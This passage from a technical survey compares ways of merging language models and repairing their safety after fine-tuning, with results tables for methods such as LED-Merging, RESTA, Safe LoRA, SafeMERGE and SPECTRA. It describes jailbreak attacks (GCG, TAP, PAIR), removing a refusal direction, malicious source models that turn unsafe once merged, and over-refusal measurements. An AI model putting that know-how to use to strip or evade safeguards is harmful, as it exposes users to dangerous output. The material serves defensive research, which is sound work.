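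The refusal model was trained on about 29 times as much data, which might explain the whole result. To check, Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The new refusal model resisted 77.0% of attacks.

| Merge after data matching | Harm grades correct, % | Disguised harmful prompts refused, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
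| SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

Choudhary and colleagues take this as support for the size explanation, mainly because DARE-TIES now kept more grading than any other merge and lost most of its refusals. But shrinking the refusal changes did not restore grading in the other three merges (linear averaging, SLERP and TIES), so size is unlikely to be the whole cause. Grading may simply be fragile, because an equal merge halves the grading update whatever the other model contains, and the original model had almost no ability to grade.

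A direct test would scale both task vectors to the same length before merging, which Choudhary and colleagues list as future work, along with unequal coefficients. They did not measure general ability, and they tested only one pair of skills on one model with about a billion weights, so it is unclear how often larger models will lose a skill in the same way. Still, the loss they found is a good reason to test every safety behaviour the source models had, not just refusal.

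### Merging compared with training on mixed data

A developer who has the training data can pool it and train one model instead of merging several. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using ten preference datasets that covered helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. To test mixing, they trained a model on the pooled data with DPO and tried three ways of setting the proportions or selecting the examples. To test merging, they trained five models, one for each kind of data, and combined them using 12 existing algorithms and one of their own.

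Salad-Bench tests responses to harmful requests, OR-Bench tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and HaluEval-Wild tests for made-up facts. Higher scores are better. The last column averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original model.

| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | HaluEval-Wild | Combined gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | – |
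| Best data mix | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 | 7.4 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 54.3 | 0.5 |
| TSVM | 89.4 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 13.0 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 15.0 |
| Mistral, original | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 | – |
| Best data mix | 81.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 | 1.5 |
| Plain average | 81.5 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 81.1 | 58.7 | 1.0 |
| TSVM | 83.3 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 2.5 |
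| RESM | 84.3 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 3.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach, but plain averaging and TIES did worse than the best data mix on both models. TSVM and the new method, RESM, had the clearest advantage. Both use singular value decomposition to split the change to each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. They keep the strongest patterns from each model and adjust them so that patterns from different models are at right angles and interfere less.

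RESM also sets how many patterns to keep in each layer and how much influence each model has there. A model's influence is its share of the unusually large changes, those more than three standard deviations above the average for their row. Yang and colleagues say this keeps models with large updates from dominating. But their formula gives more influence to a model with more or larger outlying changes, so RESM could still favour a refusal model over a grading model like Choudhary and colleagues'.

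On Llama, the large gain in harmlessness came entirely from fewer false refusals. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3 but lowered the Salad-Bench score from 91.2 to 89.9, which is below the data mix's score. The model didn't become more resistant to attack, though this may be a good trade for a model that refused too much to begin with. On Mistral, RESM beat the data mix on both tests by 2 to 5 points but scored slightly lower for honesty. However, the best of 13 merging methods is more likely to come out ahead by luck than the best of three data mixes.

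Performance also varied considerably between the two models. DELLA-TIES, another method that discards changes at random, had a combined gain of 11.1% on Llama and 0.7% on Mistral, while DARE-TIES had gains of 5.1% and 1.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking of algorithms on one model will hold for another.

Evidence from outside safety is also mixed. The 2025 paper *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* reports that its method, which prunes and scales the changes layer by layer, usually beat fine-tuning on combined datasets for question answering in Chinese and English. However, in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit and colleagues (2026) tested six merging methods on four open-weight models, using 12 fine-tuned versions of each and 16 benchmarks. The methods that try to reduce interference, including ones that work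 on patterns as TSVM does, typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. The fine-tuned versions in that study were varied, whereas Yang and colleagues trained all five of their models with the same method from the same start. That difference could explain much of the disagreement, and someone who downloads models from a public hub is closer to Hitit and colleagues' situation.

Mixing the training data is the safer default for a developer who has all the data and can afford to train, because the model can learn during training when to use each behaviour, whereas merging has no such step. Mixed training would have been a useful comparison for Choudhary and colleagues, since it would have shown whether a model that small can learn both refusal and grading at all. Merging makes more sense when the data belongs to somebody else, or when the developer expects to change the balance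 later, since trying a new coefficient requires only another round of tests. A developer can also do both, as Cohere did when it built Command A by merging specialist models and then training the result further.

Neither approach removes conflicts between the goals. When Yang and colleagues trained Mistral for harmlessness alone, its honesty score fell from 62.2 to 59.0, and when they trained it for honesty alone, its OR-Bench score fell from 74.7 to 60.8. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) also reports that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

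### Unsafe source models and broken text

A merged model can inherit harmful behaviour as easily as skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones could make the result unsafe.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several such merges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 21.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and a model fine-tuned for programming answered 61.3%. The merged model answered 38.0% when the two were combined with task arithmetic and 45.0% with TIES. Merging Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mathematics model, which answered 42.0% on its own, raised the rate less, to 26.5% with task arithmetic and 35.8% with TIES.

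These merges all fell between their two source models in safety, but a merged model can be less safe than either source. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 54.8% of the harmful requests and a mathematics model based on Mistral answered 46.0%, but their TIES merge answered 62.0%. On SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests, the source models answered 53.1% and 69.6%, and the merge answered 79.8%.

That makes it risky to judge a merge by the models that went into it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merges of instruction-tuned models with their own pre-trained bases. As the share of the base increased, scores on a toxicity test fell to roughly the base model's level. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but they are weak evidence about refusals, since a model can know something dangerous and still decline to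 explain it. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. The Mistral merge combined two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't refute this directly, but it shows why the claim needs testing. Even if the claim is true, the merge could still be less safe than the fine-tuned model a company's customers were using before.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to treat safety as one more skill for the merge to preserve. They generated synthetic safety data and used it to optimise how the models were combined, so that a combination that no longer refused harmful requests would score badly. The developer has to repeat this optimisation for every new merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues point out that the safety scores came from a classifier's judgements of responses to fixed prompts. A merge that does well on those prompts may still fail against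 an attacker who adapts.

A hostile supplier can also prepare a model that looks safe until someone merges it. Ma, Shi and colleagues cite three studies of malicious source models from 2026.

Merging can also damage a model's ability to write. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on 16 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers merged models to bring them closer to human preferences, both by blending two models and by extrapolating, which means continuing past one model in the direction away from the other. Parts of the output could degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve. This is a particular concern when scaling up a safety vector, as Jain and colleagues did, because using a coefficient above 1 is a form of extrapolation.

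Ma, Liu and colleagues describe extreme cases. One merge of three Llama models repeated phrases such as "the answer is 42" whatever the input. Another, of two 13-billion-weight models, stopped following ordinary instructions. A model in that state would have a very low attack success rate because it gives no useful answers to anyone, so the researchers left its safety scores out of their results. Developers should be equally suspicious of a very low score until the model has passed ordinary tests.

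### Algorithms that try to protect safety

LED-Merging, the method that Ma, Liu and colleagues propose, takes a different approach to conflicts from TIES. It uses a small set of example questions and answers for each skill to estimate which weights matter, and leaves out the changes that two skills would both make to an important weight. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each weight θ, compute the importance score I(θ) = average of |θ × ∂L/∂θ| over the examples, where L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Do this for both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
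2. For each skill, select the weights that rank near the top in both models.
3. Remove from every selection any weight that more than one skill has selected, then add the remaining changes to the base.

In the four-weight example, if LED-Merging selects the first and second weights for safety and the second and third for the task, the merged change with coefficients of 1 is (0.40, 0.00, 0.08, 0.00). Both selections include the second weight, so LED-Merging leaves it at its base value, whereas TIES kept the safety change to that weight because it was larger.

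The table shows results, as percentages, for the merges of Mistral-7B-Instruct with the mathematics model. GSM8K tests school-level mathematics, and MATH tests competition mathematics.

| Model | HarmBench answered (lower is better) | SORRY-Bench answered (lower is better) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.8 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics model | 46.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
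| Task arithmetic | 55.8 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 15.1 |
| TIES | 62.0 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 13.5 |
| LED-Merging without the third step | 63.0 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 24.2 | 50.3 | 14.2 |

LED-Merging made the model much safer, but the merged model scored 50.3% on GSM8K, no better at school mathematics than Mistral-7B-Instruct had been before the merge. Both effects come from the third step, which discards every contested change. Without it, the merged model kept most of the mathematical skill but answered nearly two thirds of HarmBench's harmful requests. The step removes much of the skill the developer wanted from the merge because that skill and safety depend on many of the same weights. When Ma, Liu and colleagues compared the most important fifth of Llama-3-8B's weights for safety with the most important fifth for mathematics or code, they found many in common, particularly in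 the attention layers.

Ma, Liu and colleagues say that LED-Merging preserves 95% of usefulness, and cite a score of 52.4% on GSM8K for a merge of three Llama models. The mathematics model alone scored 79.0%, so the merge kept about two thirds of its score. The other algorithms also scored poorly, with 53.0% for TIES and 13.1% for task arithmetic. Programming ability was better preserved. A merge of only the Instruct and programming models solved 47.2% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 33.6% for the programming model alone, and answered 14.8% of HarmBench's harmful requests.

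On each test, the merged Mistral model was surprisingly much safer than the safer of its two source models. It might have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it might just refuse more of everything. It is unclear which, because none of the tests measured false refusals. The tests were also static, and Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that a deployed model would need further protection against adaptive attacks.

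Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, search for merged weights that stay close to an aligned model in the directions that matter for safety. Their method minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_geo + λ_align L_align + λ_bud L_bud

The first part keeps the merged model close to the specialist models. It measures distance by how much a change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities, so a large change to a weight that hardly affects the output counts as small. The second part penalises movement away from the aligned model along directions the method has identified as important for alignment. The third adds a penalty when the total loss of alignment exceeds a set limit. The two λ values determine how much safety counts relative to keeping the specialists' skills.

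Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families, including Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. The versions of these four that they name, or the standard versions where they name none, have 3.8 to 9 billion weights. AlignMerge improved alignment scores and matched or beat the best specialist at following instructions, reasoning and helpfulness. Its merged models also drifted less along the protected directions than those made with TIES and three other methods, but the loss nearly guarantees this. One of the alignment scores, which measures how clearly aligned and misaligned behaviour separate in the activations, is also part of the method. The improvements in toxicity and in another model's ratings are more informative because the method doesn't optimise them directly.

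AlignMerge assumes that alignment has its own directions in the weights, but filtering experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Some of its success may come simply from keeping the merged model close to an aligned one. A good test would be to protect an equal number of random directions instead.

### Choosing the source models and checking the merge

Before merging, a developer should find out who made each source model, which version of the base it came from and what data it was trained on. Models with the same name can come from different versions of the base, and a task vector calculated from the wrong version includes changes unrelated to the task. Some models on public hubs have had their refusals deliberately removed, and their labels may not mention it. A model from an unknown supplier is hard to justify in a product that needs to resist attack, because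 a model that passes safety tests by itself may still be unsafe to merge.

It is also worth running the same safety tests on every source model and measuring the length of each task vector, layer by layer, which requires only the models' weights. If one vector is several times longer than the other, as in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, TIES and similar methods will probably favour it, and the developer can try a smaller coefficient for that model or a larger one for the other.

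One setting is rarely enough to judge a merge. On Mistral, LED-Merging cut the attack success rate on HarmBench to 7.8% with some settings, but accuracy on GSM8K then fell to 42.4%. Settings that favoured mathematics raised accuracy to 53.7% but left attack success above 25%. A developer should therefore try a range of coefficients, choose one using one set of prompts and report results on another, because a coefficient chosen on the test prompts will look better than it is.

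The tests on the merged model need to cover disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the skill that was the reason for merging. Someone should also read a sample of long answers, since a multiple-choice benchmark won't reveal text that breaks down halfway through. Specialised products need their own tests. For example, a medical model could keep all its refusals but become too confident about a dose. Song and Zheng count factual accuracy and a proper expression of uncertainty among the safety properties that a medical merge has to preserve, and they consider doing this while adding clinical expertise an unsolved problem.

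## Restoring safety after a model has been fine-tuned for a task

An aligned model often refuses fewer harmful requests after a company fine-tunes it for medicine, code or mathematics, partly because its refusals depended on the first few tokens of its responses, which are easily changed. The developer can repair the weights afterwards or repeat the fine-tuning with added safeguards. The choice of repair depends largely on which other models the developer has.

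### Averaging the tuned model with the aligned one

The simplest repair needs only the aligned model and the tuned one. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, interpolate between the two:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × tuned weights

This is the same as adding the task vector to the aligned model with a merge coefficient of λ. It therefore scales down all of fine-tuning's changes by the same proportion, both those that taught the model medicine and those that weakened its refusals. The method is useful only if, as λ decreases, refusals recover faster than the new skill fades.

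In Farn and colleagues' experiments, they did. The researchers used LoRA to tune three aligned models of 2 to 8 billion weights for four tasks. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on held-out task examples. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions, and the aligned model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of them.

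| Task | Task score, aligned | Task score, tuned | Task score, merged | HEx-PHI answered, tuned | HEx-PHI answered, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The merged model scored higher than the tuned model on all four tasks, possibly because the full change from fine-tuning had overfitted the training examples. Fine-tuning had also weakened the model's ability to follow detailed instructions, and merging restored most of that ability.

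The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 9.1% of the harmful instructions before any tuning. Merging reduced this rate from 17.9% to 12.3% after fine-tuning on the reasoning task, but raised it from 8.1% to 9.4% after fine-tuning for tool use. Interpolation moves a model back towards the aligned one, so it can't be expected to fix weaknesses the aligned model already had.

The choice of λ matters more than the merging algorithm. When Farn and colleagues merged the Llama medical model with SLERP, the result answered 24.3% of the harmful instructions, compared with 4.1% when they used plain interpolation. The two algorithms give almost the same weights for models this similar, so the gap probably reflects different values of λ. The researchers chose λ separately for each algorithm, using only the task score. Developers should measure refusals as well as task performance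 when choosing λ.

### Adding a safety vector

Interpolation shrinks the whole task vector. A developer with a safety vector can leave the task vector intact and add refusal behaviour to it. This is the idea of RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, define as:

repaired weights = tuned weights + γ × safety vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning made both a useful change for the task and an unwanted step backwards along the safety vector. If γ matches the size of that step, adding γ times the safety vector cancels it exactly. Nobody knows the right size in advance, and they used γ = 0.5 throughout.

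The safety vector is the aligned model's weights minus those of a copy trained to comply with 100 harmful questions. Subtracting the pre-trained model's weights instead would have produced a vector that also contained much of the aligned model's helpfulness. One version of the method also uses DARE to discard 30% of the changes in the task vector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after tuning it on instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, on code, or on mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in the models tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned models. On CatQA, their own set of 550 questions, the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% and from 22.2% to 4.3%, respectively. The three existing sets are the fairer test because the 100 questions used to make the safety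 vector came from CatQA. The models kept most of their task performance.

A developer may instead have a domain model that someone trained directly from a pre-trained base, with no alignment to restore. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) proposes MergeAlign for this situation. It interpolates between the domain vector and the alignment vector of an instruction-tuned model from the same family. In the notation of the merging formula, that gives:

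merged weights = base weights + (1 − λ) × domain vector + λ × alignment vector

MergeAlign takes a weighted average of a domain model and an aligned model, as Farn and colleagues' method does, but the domain model doesn't have to be derived from the aligned one. It made medical and finance models about as safe as a strongly aligned model on safety benchmarks, and the models kept their expertise.

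*EnchTable* (2025) also transfers safety to specialised models, by changing their attention layers, their feed-forward layers or both. It compares its method with six others on Llama-3 models for code, mathematics and medicine. The method had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on every dataset for the medical model, and did better than most of the other methods for code and mathematics.

### Filtering the LoRA updates

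If the developer tuned the model with LoRA, each modified table of weights has its own separate update. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, check these updates one at a time and alter only those that look least like alignment training. For each table, they compute:

V = aligned weights − unaligned weights

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying an update ΔW by C mainly keeps the part that lies along directions in which alignment changed the weights a lot. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ, and otherwise leaves ΔW unchanged.

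For example, if alignment changed a weight matrix only in the first direction, by 0.5, then C halves the first number of a two-number update and sets the second to zero. It turns a fine-tuning update of (0.3, 0.4) into (0.15, 0), and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.6. This is below a threshold of τ = 0.7, so Safe LoRA replaces the original update with (0.15, 0). For an update of (0.4, 0.3), the cosine is 0.8, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged.

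The method needs no data or further training. The pre-trained model can serve as the unaligned one, and it gave Hsu and colleagues almost the same results as a model they had trained on harmful answers. They had to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Llama 2 was trained on 100 harmful examples and then repaired, its average harmfulness was 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

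### Merging only the layers that have drifted

Safe LoRA can discard most of a flagged layer's update, including any part that improved performance on the task. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test to flag layers but blends their updates with those of a safer model. The developer makes this safer model by fine-tuning the original aligned model on a small set of safety examples. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples and kept the safest resulting model. The developer can reuse the safer model to repair every task model fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

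For each layer with a cosine below τ, the merged update is:

merged update = α × tuned update + (1 − α) × safe update

In the two-number example, suppose the safe copy's update is (0.5, −0.1). The tuned update of (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.6, so with τ = 0.7 SafeMERGE blends it. The best weights in Djuhera and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.9 for the tuned model and 0.1 for the safe one to 0.6 and 0.4:

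| Weight of tuned / safe model | Merged update |
|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | (0.32, 0.35) |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | (0.34, 0.30) |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | (0.38, 0.20) |

Even at 0.6 and 0.4, the layer keeps half of the second number, which Safe LoRA would have erased.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and PubMedQA (biomedical research questions). The table shows results for three of the eight model-dataset combinations, in percent. "Harm" is the share of unsafe responses to DirectHarm, a fixed set of harmful requests.

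| Model | Llama-2 7B: PubMedQA | Harm | Llama-3.1 8B: GSM8K | Harm | Qwen-2.5 7B: GSM8K | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 55.2 | 5.0 | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Tuned | 72.6 | 12.5 | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Tuned with 2,500 safety examples | 71.2 | 12.2 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| RESTA | 57.1 | 5.8 | 74.2 | 11.9 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4 | 10.7 | 77.9 | 15.1 | 78.1 | 19.4 |
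| SafeMERGE | 72.2 | 8.1 | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task skill and made two of these models safer than they had been before tuning. This was possible because the safe copies were safer than the aligned models. RESTA removed most of what the models had learned, a much larger loss than Bhardwaj and colleagues reported. Djuhera and colleagues built RESTA's safety vector from different harmful data because the original data wasn't available, which may account for some of the difference. They also tested a method that they attribute to Farn and colleagues, but their formula differs from the original interpolation, so the results are not a fair test of the original method.

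### What goes wrong with a bad threshold or weight

If τ is too low, SafeMERGE misses layers that need repair. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would leave the update of (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. A threshold of 0.9 would also blend the update of (0.4, 0.3). If that update was harmless, the model would lose task skill for no gain in safety. At τ = 1, SafeMERGE blends nearly every layer and becomes an ordinary merge of the two models.

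SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75, which led it to blend 28 or 29 updates in the Llama models and 34 in the Qwen models, roughly half of the total. Blending only eight updates still reduced harmful answers substantially.

The weights have a similar effect. If α is close to 1, the safe copy contributes too little to restore refusals, and if α is small, the flagged layers lose most of their task training. Weights that add up to 1 generally worked best. Two weights of 0.8 would apply the equivalent of 1.6 updates to a layer. A developer who blends more layers can use less of the safe copy in each, so it makes sense to search for the threshold and weights together.

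More elaborate merging methods did no better than the linear formula. DARE performed about as well, but TIES usually brought the task score back to roughly its level before fine-tuning, and sometimes also left the model more harmful than the original. On Llama-2, a TIES merge scored 55.2% on PubMedQA, the same as before fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried picking layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by the cosine. On Llama-3.1, this reduced harmful answers only to 17.4% and lowered the GSM8K score to 42.1%. This supports the cosine test, although a score so far below the aligned model's 73.8% suggests the merge broke something more basic. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better comparison. V contains everything that alignment training changed, so a low cosine could also mean that a layer has learned something new and harmless.

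Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings on the test prompts, and so did the other teams they compare themselves with. For one model, they repeated the search on a separate fifth of the data and found a similar threshold and similar results.

### Putting safety examples back into the training

A developer who can repeat the fine-tuning may not need a merge. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned aligned Mistral and Llama models for code, German summaries and science questions, one after the other. They added the same 500 safety examples from WildJailbreak to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, with helpful answers.

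A model can learn from these examples in two ways, and the loss has a term for each:

L = L_task + β L_responses + α L_match

L_responses is the usual supervised loss on the stored refusals and answers. L_match penalises differences between the model's token scores and those of the original aligned model on the same examples. Setting α or β to 0 removes one of the terms.

The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders. The harmful requests come from HarmBench and are not disguised. OR-Bench-hard contains harmless requests that models are especially likely to refuse.

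| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, aligned | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| With stored responses | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| With matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| With both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, aligned | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| With stored responses | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
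| With matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| With both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Matching keeps a model close to its starting point, including its faults. That suits a company that was happy with the aligned model, but this Mistral model already answered half of the harmful requests. Training on the stored responses made both models much safer than they were at the start, but it also caused many more false refusals. The task scores did not reflect these differences. For example, Mistral's code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions.

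The mix of safety examples affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. In two task orders on Mistral, with both terms enabled, an even split between harmful and harmless examples reduced refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 percentage points but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

The order of the tasks also affected how many harmful requests Llama answered. Without protection, it ended up answering between 19.6% and 52.1% of them, with the highest share when the science questions came last. A company that tunes a model repeatedly should therefore test it after every round.

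Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA to the models trained on tasks alone. With τ = 0.5, it reduced Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Much of that increase is a return towards the aligned model's refusal rate of 72.4%. On Mistral, the same threshold did not improve safety, and harmful answers rose slightly to 72.4%. In one task order, raising τ to 1 reduced them from 77.5% to 50.4%, near the aligned model's level.

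### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a model's activations largely stops it refusing. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do the reverse. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model and writes it into one layer of the tuned model:

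W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The matrix Π keeps only the directions in which the layer is most active when it processes harmful prompts. For an input that used to produce the output h, the layer now produces:

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The number in brackets measures how much of the refusal direction is already present in the filtered output. If α is 0.1, the layer adds 0.5 r for a harmful request where this number is 5, but only 0.02 r for a harmless request where it is 0.2. Because the edit amplifies an existing signal, it would have little effect against a jailbreak that suppresses the signal completely.

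The edit works better with the aligned model's direction than with the tuned model's own. Chhabra and colleagues tested both directions on a medical Llama-2 model, using a simpler version of the edit without Π. GCG, an attack that optimises a string added to the prompt, succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the tuned model's direction, and 4% after one with the aligned model's.

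The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after the full method. GPTFuzz generates variations on jailbreak templates, and TAP uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. The last column covers undisguised harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Model and field | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Harmful requests in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medicine | 31.0 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 0.0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
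| Llama-2 7B, law | 66.0 → 43.0 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 58.0 → 0.0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 62.0 → 47.0 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28.0 → 0.0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, medicine | 36.0 → 0.0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, finance | 66.0 → 1.0 | 64.7 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 10.0 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Scores for knowledge of the field changed by at most about 3 points. The Gemma results are impressive, especially since Chhabra and colleagues optimised the GCG strings against the repaired models as well. GCG attacks still succeeded against the law and finance versions of Llama-2 more than 40% of the time. The researchers also adjusted α and the size of Π separately for each model, and they took some of the prompts for computing r from AdvBench, which they also used for the general safety tests.

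False refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 points. When Chhabra and colleagues applied SafeMERGE to the same models, false refusals rose by 11 to 19 points, an increase that Djuhera and colleagues had not measured. But ordinary instructions are an easy test, and neither team reports results on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw the largest increases.

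The refusal direction is not a reliable safety test on its own. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments on Mistral, matching left the direction almost unchanged (a cosine of 0.98 with the original), while training on stored responses rotated it much further (0.72) but produced a far safer model. On Llama, removing the tuned model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after matching but only 6% after training on stored responses, so the refusals of the model trained on stored responses evidently depended mostly on something else.

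### Which repairs have faced jailbreaks

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from tests with fixed prompts. Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues deliberately excluded jailbreaks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used only fixed prompts, as did Bhardwaj and colleagues when testing RESTA and Hsu and colleagues when testing Safe LoRA. In the Safe LoRA work, "attack" refers to harmful training data. SPECTRA's developers and *EnchTable* both report results against dynamic attacks as well as fixed prompts.

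Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, later tested RESTA against jailbreaks. They fine-tuned six aligned models on mathematics and averaged the success rates of plain harmful requests and three attacks (PAIR, AutoDAN and the persuasion-based PAP). Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the mathematics score, in percent.

| Model | No protection | Safety examples in training | RESTA |
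|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8 / 41.2 | 13.6 / 38.4 | 10.6 / 36.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.0 / 45.9 | 5.8 / 46.6 | 10.3 / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 8.7 / 21.5 | 8.2 / 22.3 | 8.1 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.3 / 12.1 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 6.7 / 10.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 3.6 / 67.3 | 6.7 / 67.7 | 1.8 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 5.4 / 69.8 | 8.5 / 70.9 | 4.6 / 57.9 |

RESTA halved the attack success rate on two models but made little difference on three others, and it lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 12 points. Safety examples made all the Llama models harder to attack but made Qwen and Gemma easier to attack. Another repair method, SafeDelta, keeps only selected parts of the task vector. It reduced attack success on Llama-3.1 8B to 4.6%, but the model then solved only 1.2% of the mathematics problems.

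Kim and colleagues' own method reduced attack success on all six models and lowered mathematics scores by at most about 2 points. During fine-tuning, it expresses the weights in coordinates based on the model's activations for harmful prompts and refusals, then freezes the coordinates that matter most for refusing. This protected refusals better than freezing weights in their original coordinates.

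Interpolation is the natural method to try first, because it takes minutes and needs no extra model or data. If the aligned model was already too willing to help with harmful requests, the developer needs another source of safety, such as SafeMERGE's safety-tuned copy or safety examples added to the training data.

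## Merging and fine-tuning in sequence: two worked cases

A developer can use merging and fine-tuning together, and their order affects what each one contributes. In a small 2024 experiment, merging came first, and the merged model generated the examples for fine-tuning. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, began with fine-tuning when it built Command A. It trained a specialist safety model, merged it with five other specialist models, and later trained the merged model further.

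### Merging a chat model with a critic

A model that has just given a harmful answer can sometimes identify the harm when a second prompt asks about it. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, turned this into a defence with three steps:

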